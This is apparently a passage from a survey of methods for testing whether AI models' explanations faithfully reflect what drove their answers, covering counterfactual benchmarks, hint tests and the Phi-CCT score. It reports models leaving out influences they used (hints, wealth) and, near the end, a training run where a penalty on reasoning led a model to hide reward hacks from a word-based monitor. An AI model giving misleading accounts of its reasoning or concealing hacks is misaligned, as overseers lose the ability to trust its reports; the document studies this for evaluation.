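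- Intensity ranking concordance is Kendall's tau, the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in reversed order, divided by the number of pairs. It runs from −1 to 1, and random rankings average 0.
- Cross-group position is 1 minus the share of supporter-defeater pairs in which the model ranks the supporter below the defeater.
- Intra-group clustering measures whether statements of the same kind sit together. For each statement, it takes (b − a) / max(a, b), where a is the average distance to statements of the same kind and b the average distance to the other kind, and then averages the results. Distance depends on how often the ranking switches between kinds.

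Cui and colleagues tested 21 models. These are some of the results:

| Model | Order among supporters | Order among defeaters | Order of all ten | Cross-group position | Clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.610 | 0.440 | 0.662 | 0.885 | 0.932 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.509 | 0.381 | 0.688 | 0.941 | 0.957 |
| GPT-4o | 0.317 | 0.229 | 0.637 | 0.964 | 0.978 |
| LLaMA3-70B | 0.357 | 0.343 | 0.586 | 0.887 | 0.923 |
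| Random ranking | −0.003 | 0.005 | −0.008 | 0.496 | 0.467 |

The models distinguished supporters from defeaters well but were much worse at judging strength. GPT-4o put only about two thirds of supporter pairs in its own intended order. Its score of 0.637 for all ten statements is not far above 0.556, the average for a model that separated the two kinds perfectly but ordered each kind at random. Clustering is also a limited measure, because a model that ranked all ten statements backwards would get a perfect score.

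All 21 models are now old, so the results are weak evidence about current ones. The method also has two limits that better models won't remove. A model can be consistently wrong, and a low score may result from the model writing poor statements rather than ranking them badly.

### Invalid and missing steps

A chain of reasoning can fail because a step is wrong or missing. *C2-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026) tests whether model judges notice either problem. Mittal and Arike took 450 competition math solutions in which people had marked every step as correct. In one version of each solution, a language model rewrote a middle step so that it no longer followed from the step before. In other versions, Mittal and Arike deleted 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of the middle steps. They call the first test "causality", but it concerns whether a step follows logically, not cause and effect in the world.

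The judges had to decide whether a given step follows, find the bad step in a whole solution, and rate completeness from 0 to 4. GPT-4.1 supplied the reference ratings after seeing the full solution and the deleted steps.

| Judge | Bad steps caught | Good steps wrongly flagged | Bad step located exactly | Rating with 70% deleted (reference 2.17) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% | 57.6% | 2.95 |
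| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% | 55.8% | 3.29 |
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% | 68.0% | 2.91 |

The judges reported errors in 40% to 55% of the complete solutions that had none. Missing steps were even harder to detect, since a shortened solution often reads smoothly.

A list of specific questions may reveal gaps better than an overall rating. *From Cause to Effect* (2026) evaluates causal chains that models write about videos. It gives each chain to a second model and asks it multiple-choice questions about the causal facts. The wrong options include the wrong agent and the reverse order of events, and one option is always that the chain doesn't settle the question. If the chain leaves out a necessary link, the second model should fail the question about it.

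*The Abstraction Gap in Vision-Language Causal Reasoning* (2026) scores models twice, once for a fluent written explanation and once for an explicit chain of causes joined by arrows. The gap between the two scores identifies models that write convincing causal prose but cannot write a valid chain. The paper describes this as a gap between plausibility and faithfulness. But the model also writes the chain, and even a valid chain may not be what produced the answer.

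### True explanations that the model did not use

The same objection applies to every measure in this section. Each one compares what a model wrote with an answer key, a graph, a body of text, a judge's opinion or something else the model wrote.

Suppose two models both say that Tom's fingers will feel burnt because copper conducts heat well. One uses that fact to reach its answer, while the other picks the answer because "fire" and "burnt" often appear together and then adds the explanation. Both explanations are true and would get full marks, but only the first is faithful.

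Du and colleagues found that training GPT-2 to both answer questions and explain its answers raised its accuracy from 69.5% to 71.1%. This suggests that explanations are useful training material, but not that any particular explanation produced an answer, because the model chose its answer before it wrote the explanation.

Clarke and colleagues provide a different kind of evidence by deleting parts of the input and observing the answer. If a model writes out a causal graph and cites it as the reason for its answer, but gives the same answer when the graph is missing from the question, there is reason to doubt that the answer depended on the graph. A similar test would distinguish the two copper models. If the block were made of wood, the model that relied on conductivity should change its answer, while the model that relied on the words "fire" and "burnt" would still predict burnt fingers.

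## Comparing stated influences with measured effects

Replacing the copper block with a wooden one changes a single feature of the question to see whether the answer follows. Researchers have turned this kind of experiment into a way of scoring explanations. It needs no access to the model's internals and has four steps:

1. Pick a concept, meaning a feature of the input that people would recognize, such as an applicant's age or a patient's symptoms.
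2. Write a counterfactual, a version of the input in which that concept has a different value and the rest stays the same.
3. Run the explained system on both versions and measure how much its output changes. This change is the concept effect.
4. Compare the concept effect with the influence that the explanation assigns to the concept.

Importance scores give a number for each influence. For a verbal explanation such as "I approved because the item was damaged," the evaluator has to derive one, for instance by asking the agent repeatedly and counting how often it cites damage.

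### Average and individual effects

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, defined the effect of a concept averaged over all inputs. Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, used a version for a single input. If f is the explained system, x the original input and E an average, the effects of changing concept C from c to c′ are:

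- Average effect = E[f(X) | do(C = c′)] − E[f(X) | do(C = c)]
- Individual effect = E[f(X) | do(C = c′), same circumstances] − f(x)

In the refund example, suppose again that the eight combinations of facts are equally common. Damage raises the approval rate from 1/4 to 1, so its average effect is 0.75. Lateness and membership each raise it from 1/2 to 3/4, an average effect of 0.25. In the case at hand, all three individual effects are zero, because the agent still approves if any one fact is changed.

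The factor named in the agent's sentence has the largest average effect but made no difference to this decision. The individual effect seems the fairer standard because the sentence is about one decision. But measuring it amounts to applying the but-for test, which can miss a real cause when the decision is overdetermined, because other factors would have produced the same decision without it.

Measuring effects avoids the common mistake of treating a correlation in the data as an influence on the model. Goyal and colleagues trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, using images in which 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. The network learned to ignore colour, so switching a bar's colour didn't change its predictions and the average effect was zero. TCAV, a method that looks for a direction in the network's internal activity that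 corresponds to a concept, still gave colour its maximum score of 1.0, probably because colour and orientation were correlated in the data.

### CEBaB

Nobody can edit a paragraph as precisely as Goyal and colleagues could recolour a bar. For CEBaB, Abraham and colleagues paid people to rewrite 2,299 restaurant reviews from the booking site OpenTable. Each rewrite made one aspect of the meal (food, service, ambiance or noise) positive, negative or unmentioned. For example, a review that praised the lobster and decor but complained about the waiter might be changed to call the lobster terrible and keep the rest. The originals and rewrites came to 15,089 texts. Five people labelled each text, and in 99% of the edits a majority agreed that the aspect had changed as intended.

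Changing the food from bad to good raised readers' overall ratings by an average of 1.84 stars and a BERT model's predictions by 1.90. Changing the service from bad to good raised readers' ratings by 0.98 and the model's predictions by 1.42. A faithful explanation of the model has to give the effect of service as 1.42, even though that exaggerates how much service matters to people.

Abraham and colleagues scored six explanation methods by the average distance between the effect each method predicted and the measured effect. Most methods did worse than a simple baseline, which finds another review with the desired combination of aspects and compares the model's outputs on the two reviews. The baseline had an advantage because it used predicted labels for all four aspects, while several of the other methods did not.

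In *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) had a language model write the edits and found that this explained models better than matching did on the same reviews. They also proposed order-faithfulness, which requires an explanation to rank one change above another if and only if its true effect is larger. They proved that explanations based on approximate counterfactuals always meet this requirement on average, while any method that uses only observed data can fail it when a hidden factor influences the data. The proof assumes that approximate counterfactuals produce, on average, the same predictions as real interventions.

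### LIBERTy

CEBaB's reviews are short, its four concepts have only simple relationships, and its counterfactuals are people's guesses at what a reviewer would have written. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, replaced the guesses with texts generated from a structural causal model. One of their three datasets consists of interviews with nurses, from which a model predicts whether the nurse will experience violence at work. They produced each pair of interviews as follows:

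1. Equations with random noise set the nurse's age, gender, race, years of experience, license, department, seniority and exposure to violence.
2. GPT-4o writes an interview from these values, a few personal facts and a template for the conversation. It runs at temperature zero, meaning without random choices of words, so that chance doesn't add further differences.
3. To make the counterfactual, the researchers change one concept and keep the noise, the personal facts and the template. The equations update everything that depends on the changed concept, and GPT-4o writes the interview again.

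For example, age and experience each have three levels, from 0 to 2, and experience is 0.8 × age + noise, rounded to the nearest level. A nurse in the oldest group with noise of 0.1 gets 1.7, which rounds to 2, or at least 20 years of experience. If the age changes to the youngest group, the same noise gives 0.1, which rounds to 0, or four to nine years. The measured effect of age is therefore the total effect, which includes the effect of having less experience. To find the direct effect, an evaluator would hold experience fixed, but the result would be a nurse no older than 32 who had worked for at least 20 years.

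The second dataset contains posts in the style of a medical forum, and a model predicts a disease from each post. The third contains job applicants' personal statements, and a model rates the quality of each statement. In the third dataset's equations, gender affects quality only through other concepts, such as education and work experience. Texts in all three datasets average more than 300 words.

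Toker and colleagues tested eight explanation methods on five models. They fine-tuned three small ones (DeBERTa, T5 and Qwen-2.5) on the generated data and used Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o without further training. Each effect is a list of numbers, one for the change in the probability of each possible answer, and two scores compare the measured list with the one from the explanation:

- Error distance is the average of three differences between the lists: their direction, their overall size and the straight-line distance between them. Zero is perfect.
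- The order-faithfulness score takes two changes to the same text and checks, for each possible answer, whether the explanation agrees about which change has the higher effect. It is the share of agreements, so 1 is perfect and random guesses would score about 0.5.

These are some of the results:

| Method | Error distance | Order-faithfulness | Order-faithfulness for DeBERTa | Order-faithfulness for GPT-4o |
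|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching with a model fine-tuned for the task | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| Matching on predicted concepts | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Matching on general text similarity | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Edits by a language model | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| Erasing the concept inside the model (disease data only) | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.42 | not tested |

Matching, like the CEBaB baseline, finds an existing text that has the new value and is otherwise similar. The best method judged similarity with a DeBERTa model that Toker and colleagues had fine-tuned to make the same prediction as the explained models. It performed far better on a fine-tuned DeBERTa than on any other explained model. For GPT-4o, it was only slightly ahead of matching on predicted concepts, so part of its lead may come from the matching model's similarity to the explained one.

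Edits by a language model, which had performed best on CEBaB, ranked effects no better than chance. Toker and colleagues suggest that language models had done well on CEBaB because they edit text much as people do, not because they recover what an intervention would have produced. This result also shows how much Gat and colleagues' proof depends on accurate counterfactuals. The test may have slightly disadvantaged the method because the editing prompt let other concepts change along with the target. In a smaller comparison on the job applications, a prompt to hold the other concepts fixed scored 0.58 for order-faithfulness, against 0.54 for the original prompt, but this was still below matching.

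The methods also had trouble finding the concepts that mattered most overall. Work experience, education and race had the largest measured effects on GPT-4o's ratings of job applicants. Both the best matching method and the language model's edits found the first two, but one replaced race with age and the other replaced it with socioeconomic background. Someone using either method to check for discrimination would have investigated the wrong concept instead of race.

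### Right order, wrong sizes

An explanation can do well on one of LIBERTy's scores and badly on the other. Suppose two tools estimate the average effects of damage and lateness on the refund agent. For simplicity, error here is the average absolute difference between the estimated and measured effects.

| | Damage | Lateness | Average error | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured effect | 0.75 | 0.25 | | |
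| Tool A | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.425 | Right |
| Tool B | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.26 | Wrong |

A manager who wants to know which problem causes more refunds should use tool A. But if better packaging prevented damage to 1,000 items, the agent would approve about 750 fewer refunds, and tool A predicts only 100 fewer. Tool B predicts 490 fewer, which is closer, but it ranks late deliveries above damage as a cause of refunds.

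Many importance scores have no fixed scale, so an evaluator may only be able to check whether they rank the effects in the right order. Order-faithfulness doesn't help when the effects are equal, as in the refund case, where all three individual effects are zero. It also penalizes swapping two nearly equal effects as much as swapping a large effect and a small one.

### "Walk the Talk?"

LIBERTy tests tools that produce numbers, while *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to the reasons that models write in ordinary language. In one example, Matton and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was more qualified to be a nurse. The model chose the woman in 74% of 100 runs. When they swapped the genders and changed nothing else, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, in 70% of runs. Its explanations often cited age and almost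 always cited skills or personality, but never gender.

Simpler tests ask only whether an explanation mentions a feature that changed the answer. Matton and colleagues instead compare every concept in a question, using two quantities:

- The causal effect is how much the distribution of answers changes when the concept changes. They measure it with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the sum of P(y) × log(P(y)/Q(y)) over the possible answers y, where P is the distribution after the change and Q the one before. It is zero if the distributions are the same. When there are several alternative values, they average over them.
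- The implied effect is the share of explanations that say or suggest that the concept influenced the answer.

For gender in the nursing example, the causal effect is 0.70 × log(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 × log(0.30/0.74), or about 0.42, and the implied effect is 0. The faithfulness score for a question is the correlation between the causal and implied effects across the question's concepts. It ranges from −1 to 1 and is high if the model mostly cites the concepts that affect its answers most.

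GPT-4o listed the concepts, wrote the edited questions and judged which concepts each explanation cited. The explained model then answered every version 50 times. Fifty answers give only a rough estimate of a concept's effect, so Matton and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the whole dataset. They assumed that concepts of the same kind, such as those about social identity, have effects of similar size, though not necessarily in the same direction. They also assumed that the explained model is about equally faithful across similar questions.

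The evaluation used 30 questions designed to provoke social bias and 30 from medical licensing exams. The ranges are 90% credible intervals, which show the uncertainty in each score.

| Model | Social bias questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |

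Matton and colleagues conclude that GPT-3.5 was more faithful than the two stronger models, but the ranges overlap so much that this order is uncertain. The omissions in the explanations are better evidence about faithfulness. In one question, a rich man and a low-income man are helping at a bake sale, and the model is asked who is incompetent. The low-income man is asking for help with the measurements while the rich man checks the oven. GPT-4o almost always answered that it couldn't tell, and its explanations cited the men's tasks every time but never their wealth. Yet the measured effect of wealth was 0.64, while that of the tasks was 0.03. When the question no longer mentioned wealth, GPT-4o often chose the man asking for help. So GPT-4o declined to choose partly because the question included a sensitive topic, probably as a result of safety training, but it gave the question's ambiguity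 as the reason.

The correlation across the question's three concepts is −0.50, and the statistical model moves it to −0.34 in light of the other questions.

On a medical question about a young woman with an eating disorder, Claude's explanations always cited her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07, but never her mental state on arrival, which had the largest effect, at 0.32. A doctor reading only the explanations would not have known that her mental state affected the answer. The method also found good explanations. All three models scored about 0.95 on five of the social bias questions that had clear answers, such as one asking who stayed in a car when the text said who did.

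A high score can be misleading because correlation ignores the size of the effects. In one question about a wheelchair user and a jogger, Claude's explanations always cited what the two people were doing and nothing else. That concept had an effect of 0.03, and the other two concepts each had an effect of 0.02. Almost nothing in the question affected the answer, yet the explanations scored 0.82 because the cited concept had a slightly larger effect than the others. Evaluators should report the effects alongside the correlation. Also, citing a concept often doesn't mean claiming that it had a large effect, so a model that always lists a minor but real influence would score lower for being thorough.

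### Removing cited concepts from clinical questions

*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) describes a simpler test, run on six models with 150 medical exam questions. Each model answered a question and listed the clinical concepts behind its answer. The researchers then removed each concept from the question in turn and asked again. Their score is the share of cited concepts whose removal changed the answer.

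Only 23.3% of the concepts passed. Model averages ranged from 13% for MiniMax-M2.5 to 33% for a version of DeepSeek-R1. Symptoms had the lowest pass rate of the reported concept types, at 19.2%. Correct answers scored lower than incorrect ones (0.212 against 0.398), and models that repeated the same answer more consistently also scored lower. Bolla and colleagues suggest that models often reach correct answers by shortcuts and then add plausible clinical reasons.

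That may be true, but the test can't establish it. Medical exam questions often contain several clues to the same diagnosis, so the answer, like the refund, may be overdetermined. A refund agent that looked up and cited all three facts would score zero, even though its explanation would be faithful and complete. Overdetermination could also explain why correct answers scored lower, since extra clues make a question easier to get right and its answer harder to change.

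Chance can push the score in the other direction. If a model gives one answer in 80% of runs and another in 20%, two runs on the same question will disagree 32% of the time. Bolla and colleagues do not describe a control in which they repeated the question unchanged, so some of the changes they attribute to a concept may be random. An inconsistent model would get a higher score for this reason alone, which fits the pattern they found.

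In a worked example from Bolla and colleagues, a newborn has a small jaw, a cleft palate and a heart defect, and GPT-4o-mini answers that tests will show a low level of parathyroid hormone. The model cites five concepts, of which three pass. Two of those three, DiGeorge syndrome and hypoparathyroidism, are conclusions the model drew, and neither appears in the researchers' summary of the case. They don't explain what they removed to test these two concepts.

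The 23.3% figure is therefore best read as the share of cited concepts that passed a but-for test, with an unknown amount of noise. It does not mean that the other 76.7% had no influence on the models' answers. Repeating the unedited question would show how much of the score is due to chance. Bolla and colleagues propose removing several concepts at once in future work.

### Interactions, bad edits and synthetic data

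Every method in this section changes one concept at a time, so none can detect overdetermination. Edits that change several concepts at once can detect it, but the number of combinations doubles with each added concept.

Changing one concept alone may not be possible. Matton and colleagues used GPT-4o to identify the concepts in a question about a Black man and a White woman. It listed both "the genders of the individuals" and "the social identities of the individuals", although the second includes the first. The measured effects of these concepts on GPT-4o's own answers were 0.51 and 1.24 respectively, but we can't tell from these figures how much of the second effect was due to gender. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that their method sometimes fails on correlated concepts.

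The edits can also be flawed. Matton and colleagues asked GPT-4o to flag any of its edited questions that no longer made sense, but it rarely flagged any and was sometimes wrong when it did, so they dropped the check. For the medical questions, they removed details instead of changing them, because it was hard to say what a slightly different test result should mean. *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* (2026) proposes a stricter procedure that generates chains of edits and rejects the unfaithful ones, then uses the rest to build a causal graph of the concepts behind a model's predictions. However, the model being explained also identifies the concepts and generates the data, so it may overlook the same influences that its explanations leave out.

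LIBERTy avoids inconsistent editing but depends on synthetic text. As Toker and colleagues argue, its equations needn't match the real causes of workplace violence or disease, because the test concerns what influences the model. But a model could respond differently to real job applications than to ones GPT-4o wrote, and the best explanation method for one might not be the best for the other. The reversal in rankings between CEBaB and LIBERTy shows that the best method can depend on the benchmark.

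The generated texts also don't always express the intended concepts. Human readers could find 94.2% of the intended values on average, but only 84.7% in the job applications, perhaps because GPT-4o avoids stating sensitive details. If a text never conveys an applicant's race, changing race in the equations will appear to have little effect, even on a model that would discriminate if the text conveyed it. Before relying on LIBERTy's rankings for real applications, an evaluator should repeat the comparison on a small set of them and have people check that each edit changes only what was intended.

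## Testing whether an explanation mentions what changed the answer

Measuring how strongly each concept affects an answer takes many runs and careful editing. A simpler test adds one thing to the input, such as a word or a hint, and checks whether the answer changes. If it does, the addition influenced the answer, and a faithful explanation should mention it.

### Inserting a word

In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) trained an editor model to insert words that would change a classifier's answer, and also tried inserting random words. If the answer changed and the new explanation left out the inserted word, they counted the explanation as unfaithful. The editor's insertions exposed such a failure for up to 46.38% of inputs, and the editor's and random insertions together did so for up to 59.04%. These figures count inputs where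 the search found at least one failure, so a longer search could only raise them. They don't measure how often an ordinary explanation omits an influence.

*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which Qwen2.5-72B had to decide whether a text supports a statement, contradicts it or does neither. In the text, a teacher in a museum tells her students to be quiet. The statement was that she wants her class to enjoy a field trip, and the model answered "neither". When the word "exultantly" was added before "enjoy", the model switched to "contradicts" and mentioned the new word in its explanation.

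In the other example, an older man sweeps the ground while someone enters a building, and the statement is that the man is outdoors. The model gave "neither" a probability of 99.8%, explaining that he might be sweeping inside. With "greyish" added before "building", the model gave "supports" a probability of 93.8%. Its explanation said only that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors, and didn't mention "greyish". Few readers would have guessed that this word mattered, so evaluators have to run the system instead of asking people which words look important.

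Parcalabescu and Frank, in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023), object that tests of this kind measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness to the model's internal process, because they compare the model's outputs with each other. The objection applies more strongly to passes than to failures. An explanation that passes by mentioning the inserted word may still be wrong about everything else, whereas a failure shows that the explanation left out something that changed the answer.

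### Planting a hint

Also in 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues tested models with cues that pointed to a particular answer. In one version, the correct answer to every worked example in the prompt was "A". The cues changed the models' answers, but the chains of thought contained other reasons for those answers.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) applied the method to reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. The researchers compared answers with and without a hint. When the hint changed the answer, they checked whether the chain of thought mentioned it. They concluded that these models often leave out hints they have used, and that developers should not rely on chains of thought alone to catch unwanted behaviour.

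Zaman and Srivastava (2026), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, ran a version with these steps:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question.
2. The researchers pick one of the other options at random and add a hint that points to it.
3. The model answers again. The researchers keep only the cases in which it switches to the hinted option.
4. A second model judges whether the new chain of thought mentions the hint.

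One hint was a sentence saying that a Stanford professor favoured the option. Another put the answer in the prompt's metadata, and a third marked it with black squares. The test labelled at least 80% of three small models' chains of thought unfaithful for every type of hint, and nearly all of them for the metadata and black-square hints. The rate was as low as 65% in some tests of two larger models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 32B.

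### The Phi-CCT score

Both tests count only cases in which the answer changed, so a model can easily pass them by repeating its whole input as its explanation. Such an explanation always mentions the inserted word but doesn't show which words mattered.

Siegel and colleagues therefore also count the insertions that had no effect. Their score, Phi-CCT, is the correlation between influence (1 if the answer changed, otherwise 0) and mention (1 if the explanation includes the inserted word, otherwise 0). It runs from −1 to 1, and a model that is equally likely to mention a word whether or not it changed the answer scores 0 on average. An earlier version, CCT, measured influence by how much the model's probabilities changed. Phi-CCT accounted for 92% of the variation in CCT scores. It needs only the model's text, so evaluators can use it on models whose developers don't release probabilities.

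Suppose an evaluator tries 100 insertions and gets these results:

| | Word mentioned | Word not mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Answer changed | 16 | 4 |
| Answer unchanged | 16 | 64 |

For a table like this, the correlation is the product of one diagonal minus the product of the other, divided by the square root of the product of the row and column totals:

Phi-CCT = (16 × 64 − 4 × 16) / √(20 × 80 × 32 × 68) = 960 / 1,866 = 0.51

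The older test would use only the top row and give 16/20, or 80%.

Phi-CCT also depends on how often the insertions change the answer, which mostly reflects the evaluator's choice of words. The next table compares two invented models. The detailed one mentions 80% of influential words and 20% of irrelevant ones, as in the example above, while the brief one mentions 50% and 1%.

| Insertions that change the answer | Detailed model | Brief model |
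|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| 20% | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| 1% | 0.15 | 0.40 |

Each model behaves the same in every row, but the ranking reverses. When influential words are rare, even a model that rarely mentions irrelevant words will mention far more of them than influential ones. This happened on one of the three datasets that Siegel and colleagues used, where only 1.4% of insertions changed Qwen2.5-72B's answer and the model appeared more faithful when told to be concise.

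Their remedy, F-AUROC, uses explanations of five different lengths from the same model. Each length gives one point on a plot of the share of influential words mentioned against the share of irrelevant words mentioned. The score is the area under the outer boundary of these points. It ranges from 0.5 to 1 and doesn't depend on how rare influential words are. If the two invented models were one model under two different length instructions, that model would score 0.85 in every row of the table.

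Siegel and colleagues tested 75 models on ordinary common-sense tasks and found that larger and more accurate models gave more faithful explanations on every measure. They point out that an accurate model's real reasons on such tasks are probably also the ones people find plausible, so the trend may not hold when a model has an incentive to hide its real reasons.

### When the test penalizes a real ground

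Suppose a member's refund request says an item arrived late but intact, and the evaluator edits the request to say the item was damaged. The refund agent approves both versions. If it explains the second decision by saying "I approved because the item was damaged," Phi-CCT counts this as mentioning something that had no influence, which lowers the score.

This is a mistake whether the agent looked up all three facts or stopped at the damage report, because damage was a ground for approval. Adding lateness or membership after the other two facts wouldn't change the decision either, so the agent would lose marks for citing any of the three. The explanation "I approved because the request met our policy" would pass all three tests.

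Hint tests mostly avoid this problem because the hint points to an option the model didn't choose at first. The problem is more serious when evaluators add real evidence to a case that already has enough.

### Training models on the test

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (July 2026) used this test as a training signal in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*. In their example, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the model has to say whether the motive was to help or to take credit. If adding the word "secretly" changes the answer to taking credit, the explanation should mention that word, and if the answer stays the same, it should not. The model receives a reward of 1 when the explanation follows this rule and 0 when it doesn't.

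The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B by reinforcement learning. Each model wrote 16 explanations for each prompt, and training made explanations with above-average rewards more likely. The inserted word changed the answer in half of the training cases, so a model that always or never mentioned it would receive an average reward of only 0.5.

For comparison, they used ordinary supervised training to teach the models to judge, yes or no, whether a word had changed their answer. The correlation between these judgments and the truth rose from −0.013 to 0.537 for Llama and from 0.110 to 0.552 for Qwen. But when those models explained their decisions, they still failed to mention the influential words and often wrote that a word had no effect. Reinforcement learning taught them to include the words in their explanations, raising Phi-CCT from near zero to 0.536 for Llama and 0.404 for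 Qwen.

The models also trained on hints about the user's opinion or someone else's, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A." The paper reports the same scores for supervised training and reinforcement learning on these hints, 0.664 for Llama and 0.607 for Qwen. One method's scores may be a copying error, so the results for random words are safer to rely on.

A little evidence suggests that the models learned something more general than a habit of repeating odd adverbs. Llama, trained only on random words, scored 0.178 on opinion hints. But training on hints didn't help with random words, and Qwen showed no transfer in either direction. Cheah and colleagues also checked whether the models were including the word by copying more of the prompt, and found no significant increase in copying. The explanations became shorter, especially when they didn't mention the inserted word.

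The labels are a bigger source of uncertainty. Cheah and colleagues labelled which words changed each model's answers before training began, and did not update those labels as the model changed. They acknowledge that part of the improvement may come from the model's decisions moving towards the old labels. They also didn't measure whether training made the answers less accurate. The reward uses the same yes-or-no comparison as Phi-CCT, so it would train the refund agent in the case above to stop mentioning damage.

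### Does silence about a hint prove unfaithfulness?

Zaman and Srivastava argue that a chain of thought that omits a hint that changed the answer may be incomplete but still accurate about the reasoning it does report, since any chain of thought has to leave things out.

Some of their evidence comes from tests that remove the chain of thought or make the model unlearn one of the chain's steps. For some models, more than half of the chains that had failed the hint test counted as faithful under these tests. But these tests measure whether the reasoning influenced the answer, not whether it disclosed the hint.

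They also generated 128 responses to each question and calculated faithful@k, the chance that at least one of k responses mentions the hint. If n responses switched to the hinted answer and c of those mention the hint, then:

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With professor hints, Gemma 3 4B's score rose to almost 0.9 at k = 16, while the two small Llama models stayed below 0.5. With metadata or black-square hints, all three models' scores hardly rose. Zaman and Srivastava take Gemma's rise as a sign that the model could generate explanations that mentioned the professor's influence, but often left it out. They think explanations that were only occasionally faithful, at random, would not produce this pattern.

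That inference is weak. Faithful@k tends to rise with k whenever some responses mention the hint, whatever the reason. If 10 out of 100 responses mention it, faithful@1 is 0.10 and faithful@16 is 0.84. If almost none do, the curve stays nearly flat, as it did for metadata and black squares. A person who reads only one response also gains nothing from a mention in one of the other 15.

The judge's errors add more doubt. Compared with the researchers' own labels, it found only 31% of the real mentions, and only 36% of the mentions it reported were real. Missed mentions make models look less faithful in the original test, while false ones can raise faithful@k. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the tests that alter the reasoning, this time with only chains that contained no words from the hint, and their conclusions held.

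Their best evidence separates two routes by which a hint can affect the answer. Let p(question, reasoning) be the probability of the hinted option:

- Direct effect = p(question with hint, original reasoning) − p(original question, original reasoning)
- Indirect effect = p(original question, reasoning written with the hint) − p(original question, original reasoning)

For example, suppose the model has a 10% chance of choosing the hinted option without the hint. If researchers add the hint but keep the original reasoning and the chance rises to 40%, the direct effect is 30 percentage points. If they remove the hint but keep the reasoning the model wrote after seeing it and the chance is 35%, the indirect effect is 25 points. With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three datasets, even though the reasoning didn't mention the hint.

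This shows that the written reasoning affected the answer, but leaving out the professor's opinion is still a fault. That opinion may have led the model to write a one-sided argument for option B, which may then have led it to choose B. A reader would see the argument without learning why the model made it.

Zaman and Srivastava are right that the hint test measures whether an explanation discloses one known influence, and a failure doesn't mean that everything else in the explanation is false. Whether to call the failure "unfaithful" depends partly on whether faithfulness requires completeness, as Barez and colleagues hold. The omission matters for oversight whatever we call it, because someone checking whether a model defers to authority needs to know that the professor's opinion influenced the answer.

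### When models stop following hints

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that a hint test can only score cases in which the hint changed the answer, and hints change better models' answers less often. Tests that look for unfaithful explanations of reasoning errors have the same problem, which the paper calls the vanishing signal problem. It quotes Anthropic's model card for Claude Sonnet 4.5: "we do not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness."

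Suppose an evaluator asks 1,000 questions. If hints change 300 answers and the model mentions 120 of those hints, its mention rate is 40%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 34% to 46%. If hints change only 10 answers and the model mentions 4 of those hints, the rate is still 40%, but the interval runs from about 12% to 74%. The 10 cases may also be unusual, such as questions the model could only guess at.

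More questions would narrow the interval with diminishing returns, and they wouldn't make the remaining cases more typical. It would be better to change something that ought to matter, such as a patient's age when the model is assessing heart disease risk. A good model should often change its assessment when the age changes, whereas it should ignore a note in the metadata. Mayne and colleagues accept that edits like this avoid the vanishing signal. They object that random word insertions are often irrelevant or produce unnatural text. Siegel and colleagues had kept only the 5% of insertions that a model rated most natural, and most of those still had little effect.

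Mayne and colleagues' measure, Normalized Simulatability Gain, uses natural edits to test how much an explanation helps another model predict the explained system's answers. This is broader than testing whether the explanation mentions a particular influence, so hint tests remain useful wherever models still respond to hints. A low rate of following hints is also desirable in itself, and evaluators should report it next to the mention rate.

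### A penalty on written reasoning

Evaluators can also measure mention rates without planting anything, because models find their own shortcuts during training. A reward hack is a shortcut that earns a high score without doing the task as intended. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for reward hacking also accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results.

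The share of reward hacks that the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end. Words related to hacking became 61% less frequent, while features typical of hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled.

A monitor that counted suspicious words would have reported a large improvement while the behaviour got worse. In a comparable run after Google had removed the reasoning from view, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests the penalty caused the decline. This evidence comes from one small run and one comparison, so the exact figures may not carry over to larger models.

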